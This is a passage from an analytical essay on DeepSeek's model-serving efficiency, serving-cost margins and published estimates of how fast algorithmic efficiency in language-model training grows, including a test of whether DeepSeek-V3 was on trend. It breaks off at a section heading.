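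Another doubling of serving throughput would have freed 907 chips for research. How much that would have increased DeepSeek's research capacity depends on the size of its fleet, which is disputed. If it had the 20,000 H100s and H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated, serving took 9 percent of them, and the doubling would have given research about 5 percent more chips. If it had only the 2,048 it disclosed, serving took 89 percent, and research would have had almost five times as many chips.

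A fleet sized for its busiest hour has spare chips the rest of the time. The gap between DeepSeek's peak and its average was about 51 servers, or 9,840 GPU-hours a day. If that day was typical, the spare time would add up to 3.6 million GPU-hours a year, more than V3's final training run used. But it comes in nightly pieces, so only jobs that can stop and restart can use it. DeepSeek built a system for such jobs with its next major model. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a scheduler that can interrupt any running job, and a service for generating reinforcement-learning data that saves every token as it appears, so that an interrupted answer can resume where it stopped. Restarting interrupted answers from scratch would distort the training data, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption.

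### Throughput at a fixed response speed

Tokens per second per chip is the natural measure of serving efficiency, but it means little without the speed at which each user receives an answer. Chips process many users' requests together in a batch. A larger batch spreads the fixed work of each step over more users, so the chip produces more tokens in total, but each user waits longer for the next token. A fair measure of a serving optimization is therefore throughput per chip at a fixed response speed (tokens per second per user).

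*InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) introduced a public benchmark of the trade-off between response speed and throughput. SemiAnalysis has since renamed the benchmark InferenceX. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes one configuration in which raising the response speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut throughput from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second per GPU. A laboratory that tested its old software at the faster setting and its new software at the slower one would measure an about 30-fold gain in throughput even if the software had not improved.

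The benchmark's results for DeepSeek-R1 show the same effect on cost. On Nvidia's B200, a million tokens cost $0.66 at 78 tokens per second per user, $2.16 at 143 and $5.80 at 207. The B300 was more expensive at the slowest speed ($1.00) and cheaper at the fastest ($5.25), so which chip is cheaper can depend on the response speed.

The same method can raise throughput at one batch size and lower it at another. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) tested two-batch overlap, the serving counterpart of DualPipe, on H100s with SGLang, a free serving program. During text generation, overlap raised throughput by 25.5 percent with 256 requests per chip but lowered it by 27 percent with 32. Small batches give users faster responses, so a lab that promises fast responses could lose throughput by copying the method.

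Other software is built only to give each user high speed. TileRT compiles a whole model into one program that stays running on the GPU, which avoids the delay of launching thousands of small ones. In SemiAnalysis' tests of GLM-5, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, an eight-chip B200 server running TileRT reached 340 tokens per second for one user, compared with a previous best of 181 on newer GB300 hardware. But the TileRT server could handle only one request at a time. Its total throughput, counting prompts and answers, was 160 tokens per second per GPU, while a GB300 system that gave each user 154 tokens per second produced about 240 per GPU. Z.ai and Xiaomi already use TileRT for premium high-speed services, which run on ordinary GPUs instead of specialised chips.

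Throughput also depends on prompt length. On the H100s, the rate at which SGLang read prompts fell by 13 percent as the prompts grew from about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. Much longer prompts slow serving far more. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) reported up to 226 tokens per second per GPU, while an earlier test on the slower GB200 had produced more than 13,000 with prompts of 2,000. The tests were set up differently, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but an efficiency gain measured on short prompts clearly can't be assumed to hold for long ones.

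### Separate servers for reading and writing

Serving has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and memory is usually the limit because each new token requires reading the KV cache, the stored record of all earlier tokens.

If the same chips handle both prefill and decode, each new prompt interrupts the answers in progress. In a mixture-of-experts model, a token on one chip may need an expert on any other, so a single long prompt can hold up the whole group. vLLM, another free serving program, therefore supports DeepSeek's arrangement of separate servers for prefill and decode. Prefill servers compute the cache and send it over the network to the decode servers, which generate the answer.

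Separating prefill from decode lets engineers tune each group of servers for its own work. DeepSeek ran prefill on groups of four servers and decode on groups of 18. DeepEP has one mode for high throughput and another for low delay, and SGLang could not use the right mode for each phase without separation.

### Spreading the experts and balancing them

Large groups of chips help because V3 has 256 experts in each layer and sends each token to only eight. Suppose each chip handles 128 requests during decode. On one server of eight chips, each expert receives an average of 32 tokens per step, too few to use the chip's arithmetic capacity well. Across the 144 chips in DeepSeek's 18 servers, each expert receives an average of 576. Each chip also holds fewer experts, which leaves more memory for users' caches.

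LMSYS measured the combined effect of separate phases, wide groups, load balancing and DeepSeek's published libraries. Its baseline used the same chips in pairs of servers that split every layer between them. The new system read prompts up to 3.3 times faster and generated text 5.2 times faster. LMSYS attributed the faster generation largely to batches four times as large, which were possible because the new system freed memory.

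Uneven loads reduce throughput more as the experts spread over more chips. DeepSeek's EPLB evens out the loads by adding 32 copies of the busiest experts to the original 256. The resulting 288 divide evenly, with nine on each chip in a prefill group and two on each chip in a decode group. In LMSYS's tests, EPLB multiplied throughput by 1.49 in prefill and 2.54 in decode.

These gains are close to the best case, because LMSYS placed the experts using data that resembled the test traffic, and real users' requests shift over time. They also apply to a lab that had no such balancing before. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) found that a newer method, which spreads tokens among the copies that EPLB has placed, added 0.84 to 7.34 percent on two servers of Hopper chips.

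### Cached prompts

Many prompts begin with text the system has already processed, such as the earlier turns of a conversation or a document a user asks about repeatedly. A server can save the KV cache for that text on disk and load it later instead of recomputing it. If a share *h* of prompt tokens is in the cache, prefill processes only the remaining 1 − *h*, and its throughput rises by a factor of up to 1 / (1 − *h*).

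DeepSeek's hit rate on the disclosed day was 56.3 percent, which gives a factor of 2.3. Programs that work on a task over many steps resend a growing history with each step, so their hit rates can be much higher. For recorded sessions with coding agents, SemiAnalysis reported a median prompt of 140,000 tokens and a theoretical hit rate of 99.2 percent. About 1,100 of those tokens are new, so the factor could reach 125. Two laboratories with identical software can therefore report very different throughput because their users behave differently.

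DeepSeek's headline figure of 73,700 input tokens per second per server includes cached tokens. Without them it is about 32,200.

| | Reading prompts | Writing answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in 24 hours | 608 billion, of which 342 billion came from the cache | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second per server | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Servers needed at that rate | 95.5 | 131.4 |

The last row is calculated from the two above it, and its total of 226.9 servers nearly equals the 226.75 that DeepSeek reported. The figures are therefore consistent, although outsiders cannot check the token counts. The match also suggests that DeepSeek divided the day's tokens by the servers' total running time, in which case the rates include slack periods, which benchmarks leave out.

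The split between prefill and decode shows how much each optimization was worth to DeepSeek. Without the cache, and with new tokens processed at the same rate, prefill would have needed about 218 servers instead of 95.5, and the whole service 350 instead of 227. The cache made the system about 1.5 times as efficient and saved roughly 980 chips, not counting the time it took to load the saved text. If LMSYS's gains from EPLB held for DeepSeek's traffic, the service would have needed about 476 servers without EPLB. That is an overall gain of 2.1 times, below the 2.54 measured in decode because prefill gained less.

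### The 545 percent margin

DeepSeek also estimated what the day's traffic would have earned. Renting the servers at its usual assumption of $2 per GPU-hour would have cost $87,072. At R1's list prices, the tokens would have brought in $562,027:

| Tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 342 billion input, cached | $0.14 | about $48,000 |
| 266 billion input, not cached | $0.55 | about $146,000 |
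| 168 billion output | $2.19 | about $368,000 |

The profit of about $475,000 is 545 percent of the cost, or 85 percent of the revenue. The profit is theoretical because DeepSeek never collected most of that revenue: V3 was much cheaper than R1, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night. The cost includes only server rental during serving, so it leaves out staff and research.

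DeepSeek would have covered its GPU rent if customers had paid R1's prices for 15.5 percent of the tokens. At $4 per GPU-hour, the theoretical margin would still have been 223 percent. But the margin depends on the prices DeepSeek chose, and doubling them would raise it even if the software stayed the same. The disclosures useful for estimating effective compute are the number of servers and the number of tokens each one processed.

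### Outside reproductions

LMSYS published its SGLang results in May 2025, about two months after DeepSeek's disclosure. On 12 servers with 96 H100s in total, it reported 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second per server for prompts of 2,000 tokens, and said this nearly matched DeepSeek. The output figure is 50 percent higher than DeepSeek's 14,800, but the two systems respond at different speeds.

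| Decode test | Chips | Cached text per request | Output tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, live service | H800 | 4,989 tokens | 1,850 | 20–22 |
| DeepSeek, published profile | H800 | 4,096 tokens | 2,325 | about 18 |
| LMSYS, large batch | H100 | 2,000 tokens | 2,785 | about 11 |
| LMSYS, simulated multi-token prediction | H100 | 4,000 tokens | 2,172 | about 17 |

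For the three tests listed below the live service, the last column is throughput divided by the number of requests on each chip. LMSYS's best result gave users about half the speed that DeepSeek's customers got, with a cache less than half as long. The simulated run matches the profile more closely and was 6.6 percent slower, but it assumes that 70 percent of the predicted tokens would be correct. SGLang could not yet combine multi-token prediction with the rest of the system, so LMSYS imitated the extra work with dummy operations.

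LMSYS also tested each phase with unlimited capacity for the other, so no server reached both headline rates at once. A working service needs chips for both phases. DeepSeek's fleet, including its prefill servers, produced about 8,600 output tokens per second per server.

Prefill was harder to reproduce. SGLang processed 50,300 tokens per second per server for prompts of 4,096 tokens, about 20 percent below the 62,700 in DeepSeek's profile. When LMSYS simulated perfectly balanced experts, the gap fell to about 5 percent, so most of the shortfall came from uneven traffic to the experts rather than slower code. The published methods seem to transfer to other laboratories' clusters, though specialists ran these tests with help from Nvidia's engineers.

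vLLM's developers reported a second independent result in late 2025. Community tests on a cluster of H200s reached a sustained 2,200 tokens per second per GPU, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. They credited faster low-level routines and the addition of overlap during decode. That is a gain of nearly 1.5 for anyone already using vLLM, on top of what its first version of DeepSeek's methods had provided.

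Software gains are hard to separate from hardware gains in Blackwell results. In June 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* reported 7,583 output tokens per second per GPU, 2.7 times its H100 result. In September, the second part of the series reported 13,386, or 4.8 times the H100 result. Much of the gain since June came from lower-precision number formats, since the September system produced 9,087 with the older formats.

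The gap between the chips is far wider at higher response speeds. SemiAnalysis found that the GB200 system was up to 55 times faster per GPU than the H100 at 75 tokens per second per user. A laboratory limited to Hopper chips would therefore fall much further behind on fast services than on slow ones. DeepSeek ran at 20 to 22 tokens per second, at the slow end of the range, where older chips are most competitive.

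Gains measured from a model's release date need particular caution. SemiAnalysis reported a 100-fold improvement in serving DeepSeek-V4 within 26 days. Most of that gain probably reflects how unfinished the first public software was. A developer with its own working system, such as DeepSeek, would not have started from that baseline.

### DeepSeek's claims for V4

DeepSeek designed V4 to process very long prompts with less compute and memory. With ordinary attention, the work for each new token and the cache both grow with the length of the text. V4 alternates two kinds of attention layer that shrink the cache. One merges every four tokens' entries into one and attends only to the most relevant merged entries (1,024 in V4-Pro). The other merges every 128 tokens' entries into one and attends to all the merged entries. Both also keep the most recent 128 tokens in full.

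DeepSeek estimates that, with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27 percent of the computation per token and 10 percent of the cache of its predecessor, V3.2. For the smaller V4-Flash, the estimates are 10 and 7 percent. These figures are DeepSeek's calculations, not measured throughput. Compared with V3.2, V4-Pro could generate up to 3.7 times as many tokens per chip if arithmetic were the only limit, or fit ten times as many requests if memory were the limit.

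Most requests are much shorter than a million tokens. In February 2025, the cache DeepSeek used to generate each token was about 5,000 tokens long on average. V4-Pro probably needs more computation per token than V3.2 on short prompts, because it has more active parameters and attention is a small part of the work. The saving is most relevant to agents, whose prompts are 100,000 tokens or more.

V4 also came with a faster way to run the experts. It splits them into small waves, and a chip computes one wave while receiving the tokens for the next and sending out the results of the previous one. DeepSeek reported speedups of 1.50 to 1.73 times over its baselines for general serving, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The speedup reached 1.96 times in cases such as reinforcement learning, where a few long answers are often left running in small batches. DeepSeek has published the Nvidia version.

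The same work produced a rule for how fast the links between chips must be. To keep communication from slowing computation, V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of bandwidth for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H800 running at its 8-bit peak would need about 320 gigabytes per second, far more than the 50 that InfiniBand provides. An H20, which computes more slowly, would need only about 48.

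DeepSeek went further with *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026). The upper 20 of the model's 40 layers take their record of the prompt from the output of the lower 20, so most prompt tokens skip the upper half, which nearly halves the computation in prefill. DeepSeek puts the cache that must stay in the chip's memory at 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4-Flash's, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens. Extending the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the computation for each generated token by only a quarter.

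DeepSeek shrank its on-disk cache to an eighth of its former size, partly by no longer saving the detailed record of recent tokens there. When that record is missing, the system approximates it by reprocessing the last few tokens. The answers are then not exactly the same, though DeepSeek found the effect on quality negligible. Smaller files let the same disks hold more users' prompts, and DeepSeek keeps each one for at least 72 hours.

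A lab can get these savings by downloading V4 or V4.1-Flash, since DeepSeek published the weights. A lab that wants to keep its own model can adopt SGLang or vLLM immediately, but it would have to train a new model to use the compressed attention.

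## How fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and whether DeepSeek-V3 was on trend

DeepSeek was one of many companies learning to train good models with less compute. If the whole field was cutting its compute needs several-fold a year, some company was likely to release a capable model trained with little compute around the end of 2024. Judging whether V3 was unusual therefore requires an estimate of algorithmic efficiency growth, the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year.

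If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a capability that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP in one year takes 3 × 10^24 a year later and 1 × 10^24 the year after. Some researchers instead report the time it takes for the required compute to halve. A halving time of T months equals a factor of 2^(12/T) a year, so 8 months means 2.8 and 16 months means 1.7. Published estimates for language models range from about 3 to 60 times a year. Most of them count FLOP, so they exclude gains from software such as DualPipe that makes each chip do more FLOP per hour.

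### Tracking the least compute for a fixed capability

The simpler method needs each model's training compute, release date and score on some measure of capability. The researcher picks a capability level and finds the first model that reached it, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. A line through these models on a chart of compute against date gives the yearly rate of efficiency growth.

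Hernandez and Brown used this approach to find a 44-fold fall in compute for image classifiers, or about 1.7 times a year. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why the choice of performance level matters so much. If the level is easy, older designs can reach it with a little more compute, so progress in methods looks slow. If it is hard, an old design might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so better methods seem to explain almost all of the progress.

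Language models add another difficulty, because the best models soon score close to the maximum on any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. On this scale the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. The paper then divides the scale into overlapping bands and fits a line to the record-setting models in each.

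| Yearly fall in compute | Capability bands with that result |
|---|---|
| 400× | 1.2–1.5 |
| 300× | 1.3–1.6 |
| 40× | 1.7–2.0 |
| 20× | 1.8–2.1 |
| 10× | 1.4–1.7 and 1.9–2.2 |
| 5× | 0.8–1.1 |
| 3× | 0.9–1.2 |
| 2× | 2.0–2.3 and 2.1–2.4 |

Each band held only 6 to 12 models. The median rate is about 10, but moving the band up by 0.2 can change the estimated rate from 400 to 10. The best models improve by 0.2 in under five months. Ho and colleagues considered the method unreliable and used it only to check their main estimate.

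Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, used the same approach for models from 2023 to 2025. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he found that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, with post-training included. "Catch-up" means matching a capability that an earlier model already had.

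### Fitting capability to compute and date

The other method uses every model in the data, including the inefficient ones, and splits the improvement between compute and the passage of time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted an equation of this form:

L = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Here L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters, D its number of training tokens and t the time in years since a starting date. A, B, α and β describe how the loss falls as models and data sets grow. Better methods make each parameter and each token more useful every year, at rates n and d respectively. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, better methods multiply effective compute by e^(n+d) a year.

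The team applied the equation to 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, using each model's loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, which most people round to 3. The figure is now partly out of date because it stops in 2023 and leaves out post-training. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold gain, but the researchers noted that their data did not directly show even a 10,000-fold gain.

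#### The problem of splitting the credit

Compute budgets and methods improved together, so the equation cannot easily separate their effects. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also points out that the equation treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good methods, when some are ahead, and that a laboratory decides how much compute to use after seeing how well its methods work.

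Differences in methods between laboratories could bias the estimate in either direction. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, part of the effect of their methods is attributed to the data, and the estimate of progress in methods is too low. If good methods let a laboratory use less data, the estimate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations, where true growth was 45 percent a year, the estimate was 16.5 percent in the first case and 93 percent in the second. He cautioned that these numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ. A company like DeepSeek, with strong methods and relatively few chips, would push the estimate upwards.

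There is some evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. When researchers train models of different sizes with the same methods, β, the exponent for data, comes out at about 0.37, but the 2024 fit gave about 0.04. If β is too low, the fit attributes too much of the improvement to time. Whitfill made a first-pass estimate that this overstated progress about ninefold. The ninefold error is in the exponential growth rate, so if it applied to the whole estimate, a threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 13 percent. However, Whitfill's calculation covers only the efficiency of data use, and he noted that the two results could differ for many other reasons. The original researchers attributed the low β to the size of the models in their data.

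The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues avoids part of this problem by measuring the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe. Its equation is:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute, b is the quality of the methods, and k measures how much additional compute increases capability. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The average k estimated from three generations of Meta's Llama models is 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

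The estimated growth rate of algorithmic efficiency depends heavily on k. Estimating k from the Llama 2 family alone gives growth of about 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 family gives about 20 times. Compute bought less capability in the Llama 3.1 family, which leaves more of the field's progress to be explained by methods. The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it. Estimating k from all models at once gave between 2.7 and 3.5 times a year, and a single regression on compute and date gave 20.

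#### An estimate from time horizons

A third data set comes from METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems handle long tasks. Its time horizon metric is the length of software task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this growth to estimate the contribution of better methods.

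In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the compute gave about 2.8 times the time horizon. At that rate, a 3.3-fold rise in the horizon takes about 14 times the effective compute. Training compute grew roughly fourfold a year, so the remaining factor of about 3.5 must have come from better methods.

This estimate includes post-training gains, but its exchange rate comes from only two families. It is also sensitive to how fast the horizon grows. If the doubling time shortened to four months in 2024, as METR's researchers saw signs it did, the same arithmetic would give about 24 times a year.

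### Why the estimates differ

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, lead author of the 2024 and 2025 papers, reviewed the evidence in a 2026 post for its newsletter. His best guess was that algorithmic efficiency grows about 10-fold a year once all training compute, including post-training, is counted. He gave an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold, and described the evidence as shoddy.

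| Source | Method | Central estimate, per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, pre-training only | 3 | 1.8–6.4 in the first version |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model, Llama families | 6 | 1–50 |
| Same paper | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7–40 |
| Same paper | Least compute in each band | 10 | 2–400 |
| MIRI | Least compute for a fixed capability | 16–60 | 2–200 |
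| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons | 3.5 | 2–37 |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's judgement | 10 | 2–50 |

The intervals are of different kinds. The MIRI and Epoch AI rows give 80 percent intervals, the band row gives the lowest and highest result, and the others give 95 percent intervals or ranges across model families. In the conference version of the 2024 paper, Ho and colleagues widened the interval for the halving time to between 2 and 22 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 1.5 to 64 times a year. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a policy paper on how governments could restrain AI development, cites the full range of 3 to 60 times a year. Over two years, the compute needed would fall 9-fold at the low end of that range and 3,600-fold at the high end.

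Part of the spread comes from missing data. Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it or leave the model out. A line through the record-setting models may then rest on only a few points, and one bad estimate can change its slope a lot. One such line implied a growth rate of 30,000 times a year, which Anson Ho treated as an obvious outlier.

Excluding distilled models, whose FLOP counts leave out the teacher, had little effect on the 2025 estimate. Adding them back to the data lowered the rate from 6 to about 5. But developers do not always disclose distillation, so the set meant to exclude distilled models may still contain some.

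#### Better data

None of these estimates cleanly separates better algorithms from better training data. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would have improved a millionfold in the six years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Anson Ho doubted that the differences between the two designs could explain that much, and thought better data accounted for most of the gain. Companies have moved from raw web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data.

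Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives a smaller example. Andrej Karpathy's low-cost training project, nanochat, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggested that this might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the chips more efficiently and 8 from better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is 100-fold, or 1.9 times a year. The split is a guess, but a plausible one, because nanochat trains on carefully selected educational text and GPT-2 trained on pages linked from Reddit.

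#### Benchmarks and post-training

Developers may also tune their models to the tests. To check for this, the 2025 paper compared capability scores based on nine recent benchmarks that AI companies report with scores based on ten that they do not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, which corresponds to about a factor of 2 in compute at the paper's average k, but the difference was not statistically significant. Tuning could explain a small part of the higher estimates, but not a rate of 60.

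Post-training probably explains more. The 2024 estimate leaves it out, while the later ones use scores from models that benefited from it, and little is known about how much compute it took. Anson Ho's post lists an estimate that early reasoning models brought about a tenfold gain on tests such as GPQA and MATH. Spread over two years, a one-off tenfold gain is a factor of 3.2 a year, which multiplied by the older rate of 3 gives nearly 10. V3 answers without a long chain of reasoning, so the older, slower trend is probably the fairer standard for it.

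Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that growing compute budgets may also account for some of the measured growth in algorithmic efficiency, because some methods improve efficiency more at larger scale.

*The Price of Progress*, another 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, also found that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year, but it measured the cost of running models rather than training them. Byrnes attributes most of the fall in that cost to distillation, in which companies train small models on the outputs of ever better large ones. The agreement between this figure and the threefold estimate for training is therefore weak support for either.

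### Amodei's argument that V3 was on trend

On 29 January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He argued that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs, and that the novelty was a Chinese company getting there first.

Amodei uses "compute multiplier" to mean the factor by which a new idea cuts the cost of reaching a given result. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2, and occasionally of about 10. In a 2020 paper, his team estimated their combined effect at 1.68 times a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time. He guessed that the rate had since risen to about 4 times a year.

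Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions* quotes the rest of his calculation:

1. At 4 times a year, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much to train.
2. V3 was worse than those models, by about a factor of 2 in compute, an estimate he called generous to DeepSeek.
3. V3 would therefore be on trend if it had cost about an eighth as much as the American models.

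As a comparison, he noted that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had launched at a tenth of the price GPT-4 originally charged users, and was the better model. (A price also reflects the provider's margin and its serving costs, so this is only loose evidence about training.)

The exact training costs of the American models are unknown. Amodei said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took "a few $10M's to train" and was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, as Willison noted. Amodei's trend predicts that V3 would cost one-eighth as much as Sonnet, which matches V3's $5.6 million if Sonnet cost about $45 million. V3 was behind the trend if Sonnet cost $20 million, or 3.6 times as much as V3, and slightly ahead if Sonnet cost $50 million, or 9 times as much.

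Whether V3 was on trend also depends on how fast efficiency was growing, and faster growth makes V3 look less remarkable. If efficiency tripled every year, then under Amodei's other assumptions V3 would be on trend at 4.6 to 6 times cheaper than Sonnet. If efficiency grew tenfold every year, V3 would have to be 11 to 20 times cheaper, and Sonnet would have to have cost between $63 million and $112 million.

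Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he was campaigning for stricter export controls. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*, he did concede that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older for much less money, though the cost gap was smaller than people had suggested. Anson Ho reached a similar view without relying on Anthropic's cost figures. He wrote that if software becomes several times more efficient each year, it is less surprising that DeepSeek could get close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months, especially with help from distillation.

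#### Replies to the essay

In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, one reader asked whether Amodei had deliberately played down R1-Zero, the first version of R1. That is a fair question about DeepSeek's originality, but it does not affect the cost of V3. Another reader doubted that leading models could cost only tens of millions of dollars when investors expected such enormous revenue for Nvidia. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the cost of training one model excludes the compute used for research and for running models for users.

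Byrnes found the trend itself unbelievable, because 4 times a year for seven years would mean a 16,000-fold improvement from methods alone. He put the gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold, or about 30 percent a year, not counting the switch to the Transformer (the design behind today's language models) or the choice of good settings for it.

Byrnes suspected that Amodei was double-counting. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60 percent utilization, buys more chips, and finds that slower communication cuts utilization to 40 percent. Its engineers then restore it to 60 percent. Amodei might count that improvement as a multiplier of 1.5, but anyone who also counts the additional chips at 60 percent utilization counts the same gain twice. Byrnes acknowledged that he had never trained a language model and that Amodei knew far more about it.

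The objection matters for DeepSeek because much of its communication software did this kind of repair work. Amodei's multipliers include better ways of running a model on the hardware, which he said the 1.68 figure left out. His rate of 4 therefore covers more than the FLOP-based estimates and is not directly comparable with them.

### Testing V3 against GPT-4

A test that avoids Anthropic's private costs is to compare V3 with GPT-4, the leading model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 and came out 21 months later. That is a 6-fold fall, and the yearly rate is:

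6^(12/21) ≈ 2.8

This matches the older estimate of about 3× per year. If V3 is the better model, the true rate is higher, because matching it with GPT-4's methods would have taken more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The capability scale in the 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues allows a rough correction. If V3 was about as capable as GPT-4o, it scored 0.17 above GPT-4. At the average k of 0.168, closing that gap with compute alone would take about 2.7 times as much compute (e^(0.17/0.168)). V3's efficiency gain over GPT-4 then rises to about 17-fold, or 5 times a year. If Amodei was right that V3 was worth only half the compute of GPT-4o, the gain is about 8-fold, or 3.4 times a year. A twofold error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute would change any of these yearly rates by a factor of about 1.5.

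The table shows how far each trend would have cut the compute for a fixed capability in 21 months.

| Growth per year | Expected fall in 21 months |
|---|---|
| 3× | 7-fold |
| 4× | 11-fold |
| 6× | 23-fold |
| 10× | 56-fold |
| 16× | 128-fold |

V3's gain of 8-fold to 17-fold is somewhat ahead of the slowest trend and behind the trends of 6 or more. Some of the gain came from better data and from R1's outputs, so V3's published design and training methods account for only part of it.

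#### Why the Llama comparison gives 350

The same formula gives a very different result if Llama 3.1 405B is the baseline. V3 needed 11.5 times fewer operations and came out five months later, so the yearly efficiency gain would be 11.5^(12/5), or about 350-fold.

No other evidence suggests that the whole field was improving that fast. Llama's dense design made it a weak baseline, and the short interval magnified the difference. Over five months, a twofold error in the ratio changes the yearly rate by a factor of 5.3, compared with 1.5 over 21 months. The 2025 paper gives a more extreme example: OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain were repeated every month, efficiency would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

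A ratio between two models can be used to estimate the field's yearly rate only if the older model used the best methods of its time and the two are far enough apart in time that differences between companies matter less. GPT-4 meets both conditions better than Llama does, but it is still a single comparison. Anson Ho's interval of 2 to 50 times a year implies a fall of between 3.4-fold and 940-fold over the same 21 months. V3 is well within that range, as almost any competent model from late 2024 would be.

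## Whether the gains hold on a small compute budget

The gain from some methods depends on how much compute a laboratory uses, so a single figure, such as an 11-fold gain over Llama or a threefold gain each year, may not apply to every laboratory. For these methods, called scale-dependent improvements, the compute-equivalent gain is a function f(C) that changes with compute, C. If published methods help mainly in very large runs, a laboratory with few chips gains less from them than those figures suggest.

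### Two curves with different slopes

As training compute grows, a model's loss falls towards a floor, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The remaining distance to the floor usually follows a power law:

L − floor = a × C^(−b)

The exponent b measures how much each extra unit of compute helps. If two methods have the same b, the better one saves the same multiple of compute at every budget. If the newer method has a larger b, the gain grows with the budget.

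Gundlach and colleagues, at MIT, fitted such curves in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. For the LSTM, the leading language-model design before the Transformer, they found a = 39.7 and b = 0.067. For an early version of the Transformer they found a = 74.9 and b = 0.089. Suppose a laboratory trains the Transformer with compute C. Setting the two losses equal shows how many times more compute an LSTM would need to match it:

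gain = (39.7 / 74.9)^(1/0.067) × C^(0.089/0.067 − 1) ≈ 7.7 × 10^−5 × C^0.33

| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Transformer's distance to the floor | LSTM's distance with the same compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 3.46 | 3.93 | 6 |
| 10^18 | 1.87 | 2.47 | 63 |
| 10^22 | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1,290 |

Each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the gain, although the exponents differ by only 0.022.

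With curves like these, the gain also depends on which model's budget C is. An LSTM needs about 1,400 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, but a Transformer needs about 1/230 as much compute to match an LSTM trained with that budget. The 1,400-fold figure is the relevant one for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips and the newer method.

### Small gains at small scale, large gains by extrapolation

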